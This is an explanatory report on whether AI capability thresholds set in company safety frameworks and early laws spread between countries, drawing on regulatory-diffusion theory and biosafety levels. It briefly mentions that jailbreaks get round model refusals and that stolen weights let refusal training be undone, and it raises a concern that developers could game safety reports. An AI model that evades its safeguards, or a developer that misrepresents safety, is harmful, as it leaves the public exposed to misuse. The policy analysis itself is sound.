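# Whether AI capability thresholds set by one developer or state become international standards

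## What a capability threshold is and how one could spread

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards or duties once an AI model reaches it. Under one common threshold, roughly, a developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that could help a person with basic science training make a biological weapon. AI companies set such thresholds in safety frameworks, their public policies on how they will handle models of growing ability. Some governments now require companies to have a framework, and some laws use the amount of computing power that went into a model as a stand-in for its abilities. These thresholds started with single companies or states, and it is unclear whether any of them will become an international standard, or whether it would become stricter or weaker along the way.

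Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if those protections are not ready. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on this, because developers have to do little until a model shows the ability in question. In the weapons case, the developer has to control both what users can get out of the model and who can copy its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Users can sometimes get round a model's refusals with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead it to cooperate with requests it would normally turn down. Anyone who obtains the weights can undo the refusal training altogether.

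### The four parts of a threshold

A threshold has four parts: the risk, the trigger, the test and the consequence. In the weapons example, the risk is a mass-casualty attack by people who today lack the expertise. The trigger is the level of ability at which the developer has to act. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets one such trigger in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A model reaches it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

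Applying that trigger requires a test, meaning a procedure and a pass mark for deciding whether a model has crossed the line. In the March edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the comparison Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with 2023's online resources, assuming they had funding and up to a year but started with no specialised expertise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a very similar trigger, help to "novice" actors, but measures that help against the tools available in 2021. The year matters because both companies are measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. The better those tools are, the smaller the uplift.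 OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify how many novices the model has to enable, which could be 0.01% of them or all of them, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. Two companies could therefore adopt the same trigger word for word and still disagree about whether a given model had crossed it.

Even the company that wrote a threshold may be unable to tell whether a model has reached it. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. The company had switched on the relevant safeguards in May 2025 as a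 precaution. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. OpenAI acted on similar grounds in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. Both companies have thus acted when they could no longer show that a model was below a threshold, which is earlier than the trigger in their written policies. Another company that copied only the text might not follow the same practice.

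The consequence is what the developer must do once a model crosses the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required two standards at the weapons threshold, one against misuse and one against theft of the weights. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve those protections. It also recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation at this threshold, but it no longer commits unilaterally to following its industry-wide recommendations. The trigger changed much less. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and added the condition about catastrophic damage, but the rest of the wording is nearly the same.

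Any of the four parts can spread without the others. In the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve companies with frameworks described safeguards for releasing models, but only nine had capability thresholds. Naver and NVIDIA, two of the other three, name biological or chemical weapons as a risk but do not use a capability threshold as the trigger.

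### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Capability thresholds are related to risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A risk threshold limits expected harm, which is the likelihood of an outcome multiplied by its severity. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

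Each kind has a different weakness. Risk thresholds address what people care about, but AI developers have nothing comparable to the long records of accidents and well-understood failures that aviation regulators can draw on. Training compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it, but it tracks danger only loosely because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. The Frontier Model Forum therefore regards compute as at best a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. Experts in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about the role of compute thresholds, but widely agreed that they should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system poses unacceptable risk. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu similarly urges the European Commission to update its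 threshold and explore criteria based on capabilities.

Most companies have chosen capability thresholds, a compromise that is more closely tied to danger than compute thresholds and easier to assess than risk thresholds. Capability and risk thresholds can overlap. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the weapons threshold when the help it gives to actors with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", so deciding whether a model has the capability requires a judgement about risk.

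These differences probably affect how well each kind of threshold spreads. A legislature that copies a compute threshold also gets most of what it needs to apply it. If it copies a capability threshold without the test, each developer can interpret the threshold for itself.

### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, formulated the idea in early 2023 with advice from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others, according to METR's Chris Painter in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Its public explanation, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), followed in September. METR wanted a company's policy to cover five things:

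- the dangerous capabilities beyond which it would be unsafe to continue
- the protections needed below that limit
- the procedures for catching early warning signs
- the response if capabilities outran protections, including a pause
- the means by which outsiders could check that the company kept its word

Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind (2024) issued its first framework the following May.

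METR had international spread in mind from the start. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months, that third parties would then compare and criticise the policies, and that tested company practice would eventually supply material for industry standards, audits, national regulation and international enforcement through measures such as treaties, conditional sanctions and diplomatic requests. It thought outsiders would likely want higher standards than developers had set for themselves, and did not expect regulators simply to copy the companies. Karnofsky has since made the hope depend on political will. Company practice would serve as a floor for regulation if political will turned out strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it turned out weak.

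### The Seoul commitments

The idea reached a much larger group in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included the large American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

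Each of the sixteen signatories was to set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and to explain how it had decided on them. It could base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people would use the model, or some other relevant factor. The main constraint was that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached the threshold. Two companies could therefore both comply while setting their thresholds at very different levels.

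Four more companies joined later. The commitments are voluntary, and not every signatory kept to them. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of the twenty signatories as not yet having published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

At the same summit, ministers agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Twenty-seven nations and the EU joined the agreement, including the United States but not China, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Freshfields. Their statement did not set any thresholds.

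### Routes from one author to many

Developers have a reason to want their thresholds to spread. A company that restricts its own model does little for public safety if a rival sells the same ability without restrictions, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say in their frameworks.

Companies may imitate each other, including when one weakens its commitments. Anthropic has wanted its policy to be "exportable" since 2023 and has offered it as an example for others (Anthropic, 2026). After Anthropic loosened some commitments in February 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

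Market pressure comes from customers, investors, insurers or the wish to sell in a large market, and it can influence companies that have no interest in one another's policies. Both routes produce de facto spread, in which companies adopt in practice what no law requires of them. When a legislature copies another jurisdiction's rule, the spread is de jure. Technical standards bodies can also spread a threshold by turning loose practice into a written specification that auditors and regulators can refer to. Anthropic suggests that such bodies might review developers' safety arguments in the near term, and that countries that regulate should harmonise what counts as adequate evidence. States or companies can also negotiate a threshold directly, as the ministers in Seoul committed to do.

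The routes can combine. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, describe the thresholds they use and comply with what they have written. The law makes a voluntary company practice a legal duty but lets each company decide where to set its thresholds.

### What would count as a standard, and as raising or lowering it

"International standard" can mean arrangements of very different strength. In the weakest, companies in several countries describe a risk and a trigger in similar words, and each judges its own models. A stronger arrangement is a common floor, a shared minimum threshold that any actor may exceed. The Seoul commitments fall short of this. With a common test, laboratories in different countries would use the same tasks, comparison group and pass mark, so they should reach the same verdict on the same model. The strongest arrangement is a binding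 common test, where someone other than the developer can decide the result and ignoring it has consequences.

A threshold can also become stronger or weaker in three ways. Stringency is how early it triggers and how much it then demands, coverage is how many actors it binds, and enforcement is whether a breach has consequences. As a threshold spreads, these often change in different directions. The Seoul commitments extended coverage from a handful of companies to sixteen without setting a level of stringency. A law like California's adds enforcement, but a company that faces penalties for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. A negotiated threshold could bind many states at a level that the most cautious of them considers too lax. Whether that raises the standard depends on what each state would have done otherwise and whether the cautious ones keep their stricter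 rules afterwards.

### The common-source problem

Two documents can contain similar thresholds without one being copied from the other, because both may have drawn on a third. In a footnote to its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind acknowledges that a wider discussion informed the text and cites documents from the UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. A resemblance between its framework and Anthropic's could come from any of these, or from biosecurity experts giving both companies the same advice. Ideas also spread through individuals. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original concept and later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

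Publication dates can mislead about who took an idea from whom. According to Painter and Karnofsky, Anthropic took the idea from METR, in conversations that began months before either text was published in September 2023. The dates alone would suggest the reverse, because Anthropic's policy came out a week before METR's text.

Explicit acknowledgement is better evidence, but it is rare and usually covers only a detail. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that its use of two kinds of internal report parallels Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Meta published that framework in February 2025, more than a year after OpenAI's first, so here a later adopter influenced an earlier one. Neither acknowledgement concerns the level of a threshold. Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to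 adopt broadly similar ones. This is plausible given the order in which the policies appeared, but METR was promoting the same idea to developers at the time, and the order alone does not distinguish Anthropic's influence from METR's.

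## What theories of regulatory spread predict

Researchers who study how rules spread disagree about whether markets alone can spread a rule across borders and whether rules become stricter or weaker as they spread. Most of their evidence comes from environmental, consumer and economic policy. How well it applies to frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, depends on how closely those models resemble products such as cars and chemicals, which companies must get foreign regulators to accept.

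### The Brussels effect

The best-known theory is that a single large market can set the rules for everyone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford proposed it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), arguing that the European Union exports its standards without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Companies must follow EU rules to sell to Europeans, and many then follow them everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. This de facto spread can be followed by de jure spread, in which other governments adopt similar rules into law, either because companies that already comply lobby for them or because the EU's detailed texts provide a template.

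In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) sets out five conditions for the effect:

- **Market size.** Global companies cannot afford to give the market up.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The jurisdiction has institutions that can write and enforce demanding rules.
- **Strict rules.** It has the political will to use that capacity.
- **An inelastic target.** The thing it regulates cannot escape by moving. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
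- **Non-divisibility.** Companies find it impossible, or not worth the cost, to make different versions for different markets.

Bradford relies most on non-divisibility, because it explains why companies in some industries follow one rule worldwide and in others exploit the differences between countries' rules. Where all five conditions hold, she expects the stricter regulator to prevail even if great powers disagree.

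### The five conditions applied to frontier models

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, think large AI providers are unlikely to give up the EU's roughly 450 million consumers. That seems right for a company that sells a chatbot or access to a model. It is less clear for a model that a developer uses only internally, for instance to speed up its own research, because such a model earns nothing directly from European customers.

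Almada and Radu credited the EU with regulatory capacity, citing years of expert work on AI and decades of experience with product safety. But the European Commission has since missed a February 2026 legal deadline for guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk, according to an article on eTrade for all. Judging whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon also takes expertise that product-safety regulators have had little reason to build.

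As of February 2024, Almada and Radu considered the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk to be among the few that were stricter than other jurisdictions'. Those rules have stayed on schedule, but the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Act uses a compute threshold to determine which developers have duties, but it does not set a level of dangerous capability at which a particular safeguard becomes mandatory. European duties could therefore spread worldwide without spreading any particular capability threshold.

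Frontier developers would find it hard to escape the EU AI Act by moving. The Act applies to providers anywhere if people in the EU use their systems' outputs. A provider can sometimes declare that its system is not high-risk, but it cannot make a similar declaration about systemic risk. That classification depends on a Commission decision or a preset measure such as training compute. A developer could still withhold a model from Europe, or stay under the compute threshold by training more efficiently.

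Non-divisibility is the hardest condition to judge. Almada and Radu note that only a few companies can afford to build general-purpose models and that smaller firms build on those models, so the smaller firms cannot create a separate European version. Even a large provider might find a separate version too expensive to maintain. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* argues that software in general is easier to divide, since a company can vary code between countries much more easily than it can build a second conveyor belt. For capability thresholds, divisibility depends on which safeguard the threshold triggers.

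### Which safeguards a company can confine to one market

A company cannot usefully protect a model's weights in one market only, because a thief who copies them from a poorly guarded server anywhere has the whole model. A decision to stop training a model also applies everywhere, but a company can release a model in some countries and hold it back in others.

Pre-release testing is partly divisible. The results describe the model itself, so when a developer tests for dangerous abilities to satisfy European law, the results also apply in every other country. But if the law requires a test only before release in Europe, the developer can launch in the United States first and test later. It will test before its first release anywhere only if it wants to launch everywhere at once, or if the test is cheap enough that it gains nothing by delaying.

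Safeguards against misuse are the easiest to vary between countries. Filters that screen users' requests run as separate software, so a developer can switch them on or off by country or customer. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so a developer that wanted two levels of refusal would have to maintain and test two versions of the model. The two versions could share most of their training, which would cost far less than training a second model from scratch.

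A company may still apply the same safeguards everywhere, even when it could vary them by region. Bradford notes that some firms cannot risk signaling that they care less about some consumers than about Europeans. A developer that blocked help with biological weapons in Paris but not in Chicago would have trouble defending the difference, and few legitimate customers would want the version without the block. A company has more reason to vary a filter that also refuses ordinary questions from biologists or security engineers, since those customers might pay for a version without it.

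Paperwork may be the easiest thing for a company to split into separate versions. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's Senate Bill 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as evidence that a company will prepare one document for the law and another for its real decisions. If other developers do the same, a law could spread between states without changing the policies that companies actually use.

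The Brussels effect should thus be strongest for security and for the knowledge that testing produces, and weakest for filters and documents.

### Forecasts for the EU AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung published the most detailed forecast, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, in August 2022, before the EU's AI Act became law and three months before the release of ChatGPT. It tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect mainly among large US technology companies with high-risk systems, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They considered medical devices and some systems for managing workers strong candidates, and credit scoring and government uses weaker ones because those markets are more regional.

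Siegmann and Anderljung based much of their argument on the cost of keeping two versions of a product. If compliance requires changing a basic feature early in development, a company may have to maintain two separate sets of technology, and offering the European version everywhere could be cheaper. The draft EU law did not classify foundation models, large models that other products build on, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung still thought the law might have a de facto effect on these models outside the EU, because developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. They also foresaw that amendments might add specific rules for such models, as later happened.

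They considered a de jure effect more likely in China than in the United States, because China had often adopted laws inspired by the EU's. They expected little competition from the United States, which they thought unlikely to pass stricter laws.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* also examined the draft law and was more doubtful. It distinguished AI that is part of an international platform from AI that a developer builds separately for each client. LinkedIn's job recommendations draw on a worldwide network of users, so it would be hard to apply European rules to only some of them. A developer that builds hiring software for individual employers could follow the rules in Europe and choose which ones to follow elsewhere. It might keep the logging, which costs little once built, and skip the expensive human oversight. Frontier models share features of both, because a single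 set of weights serves the whole world but the developer can adjust the software around it for each customer.

Brookings also doubted that the EU would write the rules alone. The Act leaves much of its technical detail to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments can influence both. A standard that spread worldwide might already reflect the wishes of the companies it regulates.

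Recent evidence is mixed. A Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies found that nearly half of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, more of them in the United States than in any other non-EU country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. This is good evidence that companies are paying attention to the Act. But a company may cite it simply because it sells in Europe, and de facto spread would require the company to change what it does outside the EU. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that the Act's heavy up-front costs lead other governments to borrow the EU's language about trustworthy AI without adopting its rules.

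Almada and Radu are concerned instead that the Act could spread successfully and do harm. The EU had limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act as a product-safety law. Product-safety law treats risk as expected harm, which suits physical injuries better than, say, many small discriminatory decisions that add up. Because the EU has a reputation for strict rules, companies and the public may assume that a compliant system protects rights adequately and stop looking for harms the Act misses. Copying also makes mistakes harder to fix. The EU sought to align a Council of Europe treaty on AI with the Act, although the treaty could have covered some of what the Act left out.

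Their specific complaint matters less for capability thresholds, which mostly concern physical catastrophe, but the general problem still applies. If many states adopt a threshold that triggers too late, or whose test misses the danger, each has less reason to build a better one, and a stricter state has to argue against what looks like an international consensus.

### The California effect and its opposite

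Bradford's theory extends an older one that relies more on lobbying. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which trade strengthens environmental and consumer standards. According to Vogel and Kagan's *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002), companies that export to a rich, strictly regulated market have to meet its standards. Once they have paid to do so, they want their home country to adopt similar standards, because this lets them make more uniform products and gives them an advantage over domestic competitors that have not adapted. Environmental groups want the same law for other reasons, and can campaign alongside the companies.

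The opposite is the "Delaware effect". An American company can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them, so states competed for incorporation revenue by relaxing their rules. Delaware won, and other states could in effect demand no more than its lenient standard.

According to Vogel and Kagan, the California effect depends on two conditions. The largest markets must prefer strict rules, which they usually do for consumer protection but less often for finance or telecommunications, where a rich country may export lax rules instead. Strict rules must also add less to a company's production costs than it saves by operating to a single standard. Both conditions are in doubt for frontier AI. The United States is a very large market and home to many of the leading developers, and Crum (2025) observes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that its government has become closely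 identified with the interests of its technology firms since Donald Trump's re-election. Vogel and Kagan cite evidence that pollution control is a modest expense for most firms, but a frontier developer could lose its lead if it were delayed by several months.

Evidence from environmental regulation partly supports the California effect. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with it in the car industry, where developing countries that exported more to places with tighter emission standards tended to have tighter standards at home. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California had at most a minor influence on overall spending to control pollution in other American states between 1977 and 1994.

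One possible explanation is that car emission limits are product standards, while much pollution-control spending concerns how factories operate. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, treat these as separate cases. Product standards can become stricter or looser, and tend to become stricter when strict countries can keep out non-compliant goods. Process standards, which govern how a company makes something, should become looser, because they raise costs and a foreign buyer cannot tell from the finished product whether they were met.

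This makes it harder for the safeguards tied to capability thresholds to spread. Filters on a released model resemble a product standard. They are the safeguards a state can most easily check at its border, but a company can also easily leave them off in other markets. Weight security and limits on training generally can't be confined to one market, but they resemble process standards, which competition tends to weaken. A state with a large market could make access depend on how the developer trained and secured the model, but its regulators would then need to inspect a foreign company's internal practices.

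The prediction of a race to the bottom in process standards may be too pessimistic. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) tested for one in the environmental policies of 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top.

### Coercion, competition, learning and emulation

In the wider literature on policy diffusion, markets are only one of the ways a rule can spread. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) distinguishes four mechanisms, of which only competition is primarily about markets.

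Coercion means that a powerful state changes a weaker state's incentives until it adopts the policy the powerful state prefers. The threat can be economic, and an international lender can make it by attaching conditions to a loan. Coercion can make standards stricter or weaker, depending on what the powerful state wants. *Europe's regulatory double bind*, published in World Commerce Review, reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. That would be coercion towards weaker rules. Some EU member states and parts of the Commission also wanted changes, so it is hard to know how much US pressure contributed to the delay of the AI Act.

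When policies spread through competition, governments react to the policies of their closest economic rivals, fearing that investment or exports will go elsewhere. A high standard can last for years while every rival keeps it, then collapse quickly once one of them loosens it. Simmons and colleagues stress that the behaviour of particular rivals matters, rather than a country's general openness to trade. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, which probably watch two or three direct competitors much more closely than the rest of the industry.

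Learning means that other people's experience changes what a government believes about a policy. The evidence might favour a looser rule or a stricter one, and governments can also learn the wrong lesson. Capability thresholds offer little to learn from. If a threshold works, no catastrophe happens, but that is also the most likely outcome in any given year without a threshold. Developers can learn more from controlled trials, near misses and attempts to break safeguards.

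In Crum's theory, which draws on earlier work on "experimentalist governance", AI rules spread mostly through learning. No central rule-setter exists, so each jurisdiction tries its own approach, watches the others and borrows what seems to work. Crum thinks this fits AI better than the Brussels effect does, because the risks are so uncertain and the AI Act leaves much open. The theory predicts that jurisdictions will gradually agree on methods that prove effective, that differences will last where conditions differ, and that the EU will copy others as well as be copied.

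Emulation means copying a policy because it has become the norm among respectable governments or companies. The adopter may not be able to carry it out. Simmons and colleagues cite research finding that many countries ratified labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but welfare spending then rose only in developed countries. For AI, emulation would produce many frameworks with similar headings and few adopters able to run the tests. Holzinger and Knill make no general prediction about whether emulation raises or lowers standards, but they expect standards to rise when an outside body publicises best practice and ranks everyone against it, since the benchmark is usually the strictest existing policy.

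Holzinger and Knill also predict that if countries negotiate one standard that all must apply exactly, it will probably lie between the existing strict and lax rules. Lax countries would then tighten their rules, strict ones would loosen theirs, and average strictness would barely change. If countries instead agree on a minimum, lax countries must tighten their rules but strict ones may keep theirs. The theoretical case for a common minimum is that it raises average strictness, provided the strict countries don't loosen their rules.

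Finally, similar policies may have arisen independently. Holzinger and Knill give the example of people opening umbrellas in a rainstorm without copying each other. They argue that independent responses usually resemble each other only in general terms. A match in an arbitrary detail, such as the same length of trial, would therefore be better evidence of copying or a shared source.

### The race to the top

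In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), offers a theory of how practices spread without government action. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" then induce others to adopt it. His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

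Recruits with rare skills can plausibly influence a company that wants to hire them, even if its executives do not share Anthropic's views. The evidence is thin, though, because it is the recollection of an executive whose company benefits from the theory and who does not name the practices or companies involved. Being interested in an expensive practice is also far from adopting it. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and he proposes legislation in the same essay, so he does not expect the market to be enough.

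Amodei also concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz's main objection is that by trying to lead, Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. If Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, the better practices do not make up for the lost time. Since Amodei says that a company can improve others' practices without leading, Mowshowitz sees less reason to accept the acceleration.

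Mowshowitz's smaller worry is that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise what it values, and may repeat that praise to the companies they turn down. Those companies would then overestimate how much it mattered.

### A two-company game

A simple game shows how large such rewards would have to be. The payoffs are invented and measure the companies' interests, not the public's. Two companies each choose strict or lax safeguards. If both are strict, each gets 6. If both are lax, each gets 4, perhaps because accidents damage trust in the whole industry. If only one is strict, it gets 2 because it loses business to its lax rival, which gets 7. Recruits, customers and the media then add a reward, *b*, for being strict.

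| One company's payoff | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 + *b* | 2 + *b* |
| Lax | 7 | 4 |

With no reward (*b* = 0), a company does better by being lax whatever its rival does. If the rival is strict, being lax yields 7 and being strict yields 6. If the rival is lax, the payoffs are 4 and 2. Both companies therefore go lax and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both were strict. With a large reward (*b* = 3), being strict is better whatever the rival does, by 9 to 7 if the rival is strict and by 5 to 4 if it is lax, so both go strict.

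At *b* = 1.5, each company does best by matching the other. Against a strict rival, being strict yields 7.5 and being lax yields 7. Against a lax rival, being strict yields 3.5 and being lax yields 4. Both-strict and both-lax are each stable because neither company gains by changing alone. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. In general, a company does better by being strict if it thinks the probability that its rival will be strict is higher than 2 − *b*, which here is one half. A credible published framework can raise that estimate above one half without changing any payoff. Precedent can therefore determine the outcome in this middle range, though it would have no effect at *b* = 0.

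The reward also has to reach both companies. Suppose only one earns the 1.5, because the other hires and sells in a country where nobody rewards strictness. The unrewarded company goes lax, and the rewarded one then does better by going lax too, earning 4 rather than 3.5. A reward of 3 would keep the rewarded company strict, but the other would still be lax. For this reason, a race to the top among American developers might not spread to foreign developers unless a law or an agreement changes their payoffs.

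Mowshowitz mostly objects to what the game leaves out. Both companies could settle on "strict" safeguards that are too weak, and the game does not account for how fast they are moving. He also worries that developers could manipulate the risk reports meant to show how careful they are. If a lax company can look strict and still collect *b*, both companies face the same incentives as at *b* = 0. The race to the top therefore depends on whether outsiders can tell real safeguards from imitations.

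### Predictions that separate the theories

Similar wording in two documents fits almost every theory. They differ more on what spreads, who adopts it and when.

| Explanation | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels effect | Companies apply EU requirements in countries that have no such law | Safeguards that run only for European users |
| California effect | Companies that already comply lobby for matching laws at home | The same companies lobbying against those laws |
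| Coercion | The states most dependent on a powerful state adopt its preferred rule first | Adoption unrelated to dependence |
| Competition | A company or state moves soon after a close rival does, up or down | No reaction to close rivals |
| Learning | Adoption follows a trial, an incident or other new evidence | Adoption before anyone knows whether the practice works |
| Emulation | Wording spreads faster than the ability to run tests | Adopters that also build that ability |

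If developers compete for recruits and customers in a race to the top on safety, even burdensome practices should spread before any law requires them, and fastest where recruits and customers can see them. If companies publish safety frameworks but neglect the security of their model weights, which outsiders can hardly observe, they are probably being rewarded for appearing safe.

Loosening standards may be more informative than tightening them, because the theories disagree about who would follow. If EU law sustains global practice, companies should relax their safeguards worldwide when the EU relaxes its rules, and should change little when a rival weakens a voluntary policy. If companies mainly respond to each other, a leading company's retreat should matter more than a change in EU law. In the game's middle range, the effect could be large, because one company's retreat can lead its rival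 to expect laxity and move both to the lower outcome, even though the reward for being strict hasn't changed.

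## Four thresholds from other fields that spread between countries

Four thresholds outside AI have been spreading between countries for decades, long enough to compare with these predictions. Laboratories use biosafety levels to decide how to contain dangerous microbes, and makers of synthetic DNA check orders above a minimum length. Governments restrict exports of missiles above a certain range and payload, and bank regulators require a minimum ratio of capital to assets. All four spread widely, which is partly why they are well documented. They can show how a threshold changes as it spreads, but not how often attempts to spread one fail.

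### Laboratory biosafety levels

In September 2023, Anthropic described its AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards as capabilities grew, as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels.

A biosafety level is a combination of working practices, equipment and building design. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) includes the US definitions. At level 1, people work on open benches with microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults, as in a school laboratory. Level 4 is for agents such as the Lassa fever virus. Its barriers include airlocks or liquid disinfectant, a room for changing and showering, and a system that decontaminates the exhaust air.

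Two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), developed the manual that set out these levels in March 1984. They adapted two older American scales: a booklet in use since 1969 that sorted infectious agents into four classes, and the four containment levels in NIH's rules for genetic engineering. CDC's *Biosafety in microbiological and biomedical laboratories* (1984) presented the levels as a voluntary code of practice, and each laboratory's director was responsible for applying them.

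The World Health Organization (WHO) had published its own manual a few months earlier, in 1983. As with Anthropic and METR, the publication dates are weak evidence of who influenced whom. The American scales were already years old, and NIH hosted a WHO training workshop in June 1983, according to CDC's *Biologic Safety*. The two manuals probably drew on much of the same expertise.

WHO relied heavily on training to spread its guidance. Twenty-one senior scientists from 16 countries attended the June workshop, and WHO expected them to run courses in their own regions. It also set up centres in several countries where laboratories could get expert advice. CDC expected each country to judge how far the recommendations suited it. WHO (2021) has since described its manual as a "de facto global standard" and the foundation of national policies. According to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*, some jurisdictions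 also put the levels into law, including the EU through a directive.

The biosafety levels lost some of their meaning as they spread between countries. *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, by Kojima, Booth and colleagues, explains how. Its lead author works at WHO, whose manual had two scales. Countries were supposed to sort pathogens into four risk groups according to local conditions, such as whether a disease was already common there. A laboratory was then supposed to consider the particular work it planned before choosing a biosafety level. But both scales ran from 1 to 4, and many people assumed that a group 3 pathogen always needed a level 3 laboratory, so they skipped the assessment of the planned work.

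As a result, laboratories often became more expensive but not safer. Countries with little money tried to acquire complex facilities they could not afford to maintain, and running them could take funds away from everyday laboratory work. A review of recent laboratory infections found that most came from human factors, such as poor training or misuse of protective equipment, rather than engineering failures. Kojima and colleagues saw no evidence that complex containment made routine diagnostic work safer. Oversight also did not keep up with construction. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that only one of the 27 countries with level 4 laboratories had comprehensive national legislation on research that others could misuse.

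WHO dropped the fixed levels in the fourth edition of its manual, published in December 2020. Every laboratory now starts from core requirements and adds protections according to its own risk assessment. For example, a rapid COVID-19 test needs no laboratory, whereas growing the virus requires much more protection. Part of the old scale survives under other names. ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* matches levels 2 and 3 to WHO's new "heightened control measures", and level 4 to "maximum containment measures".

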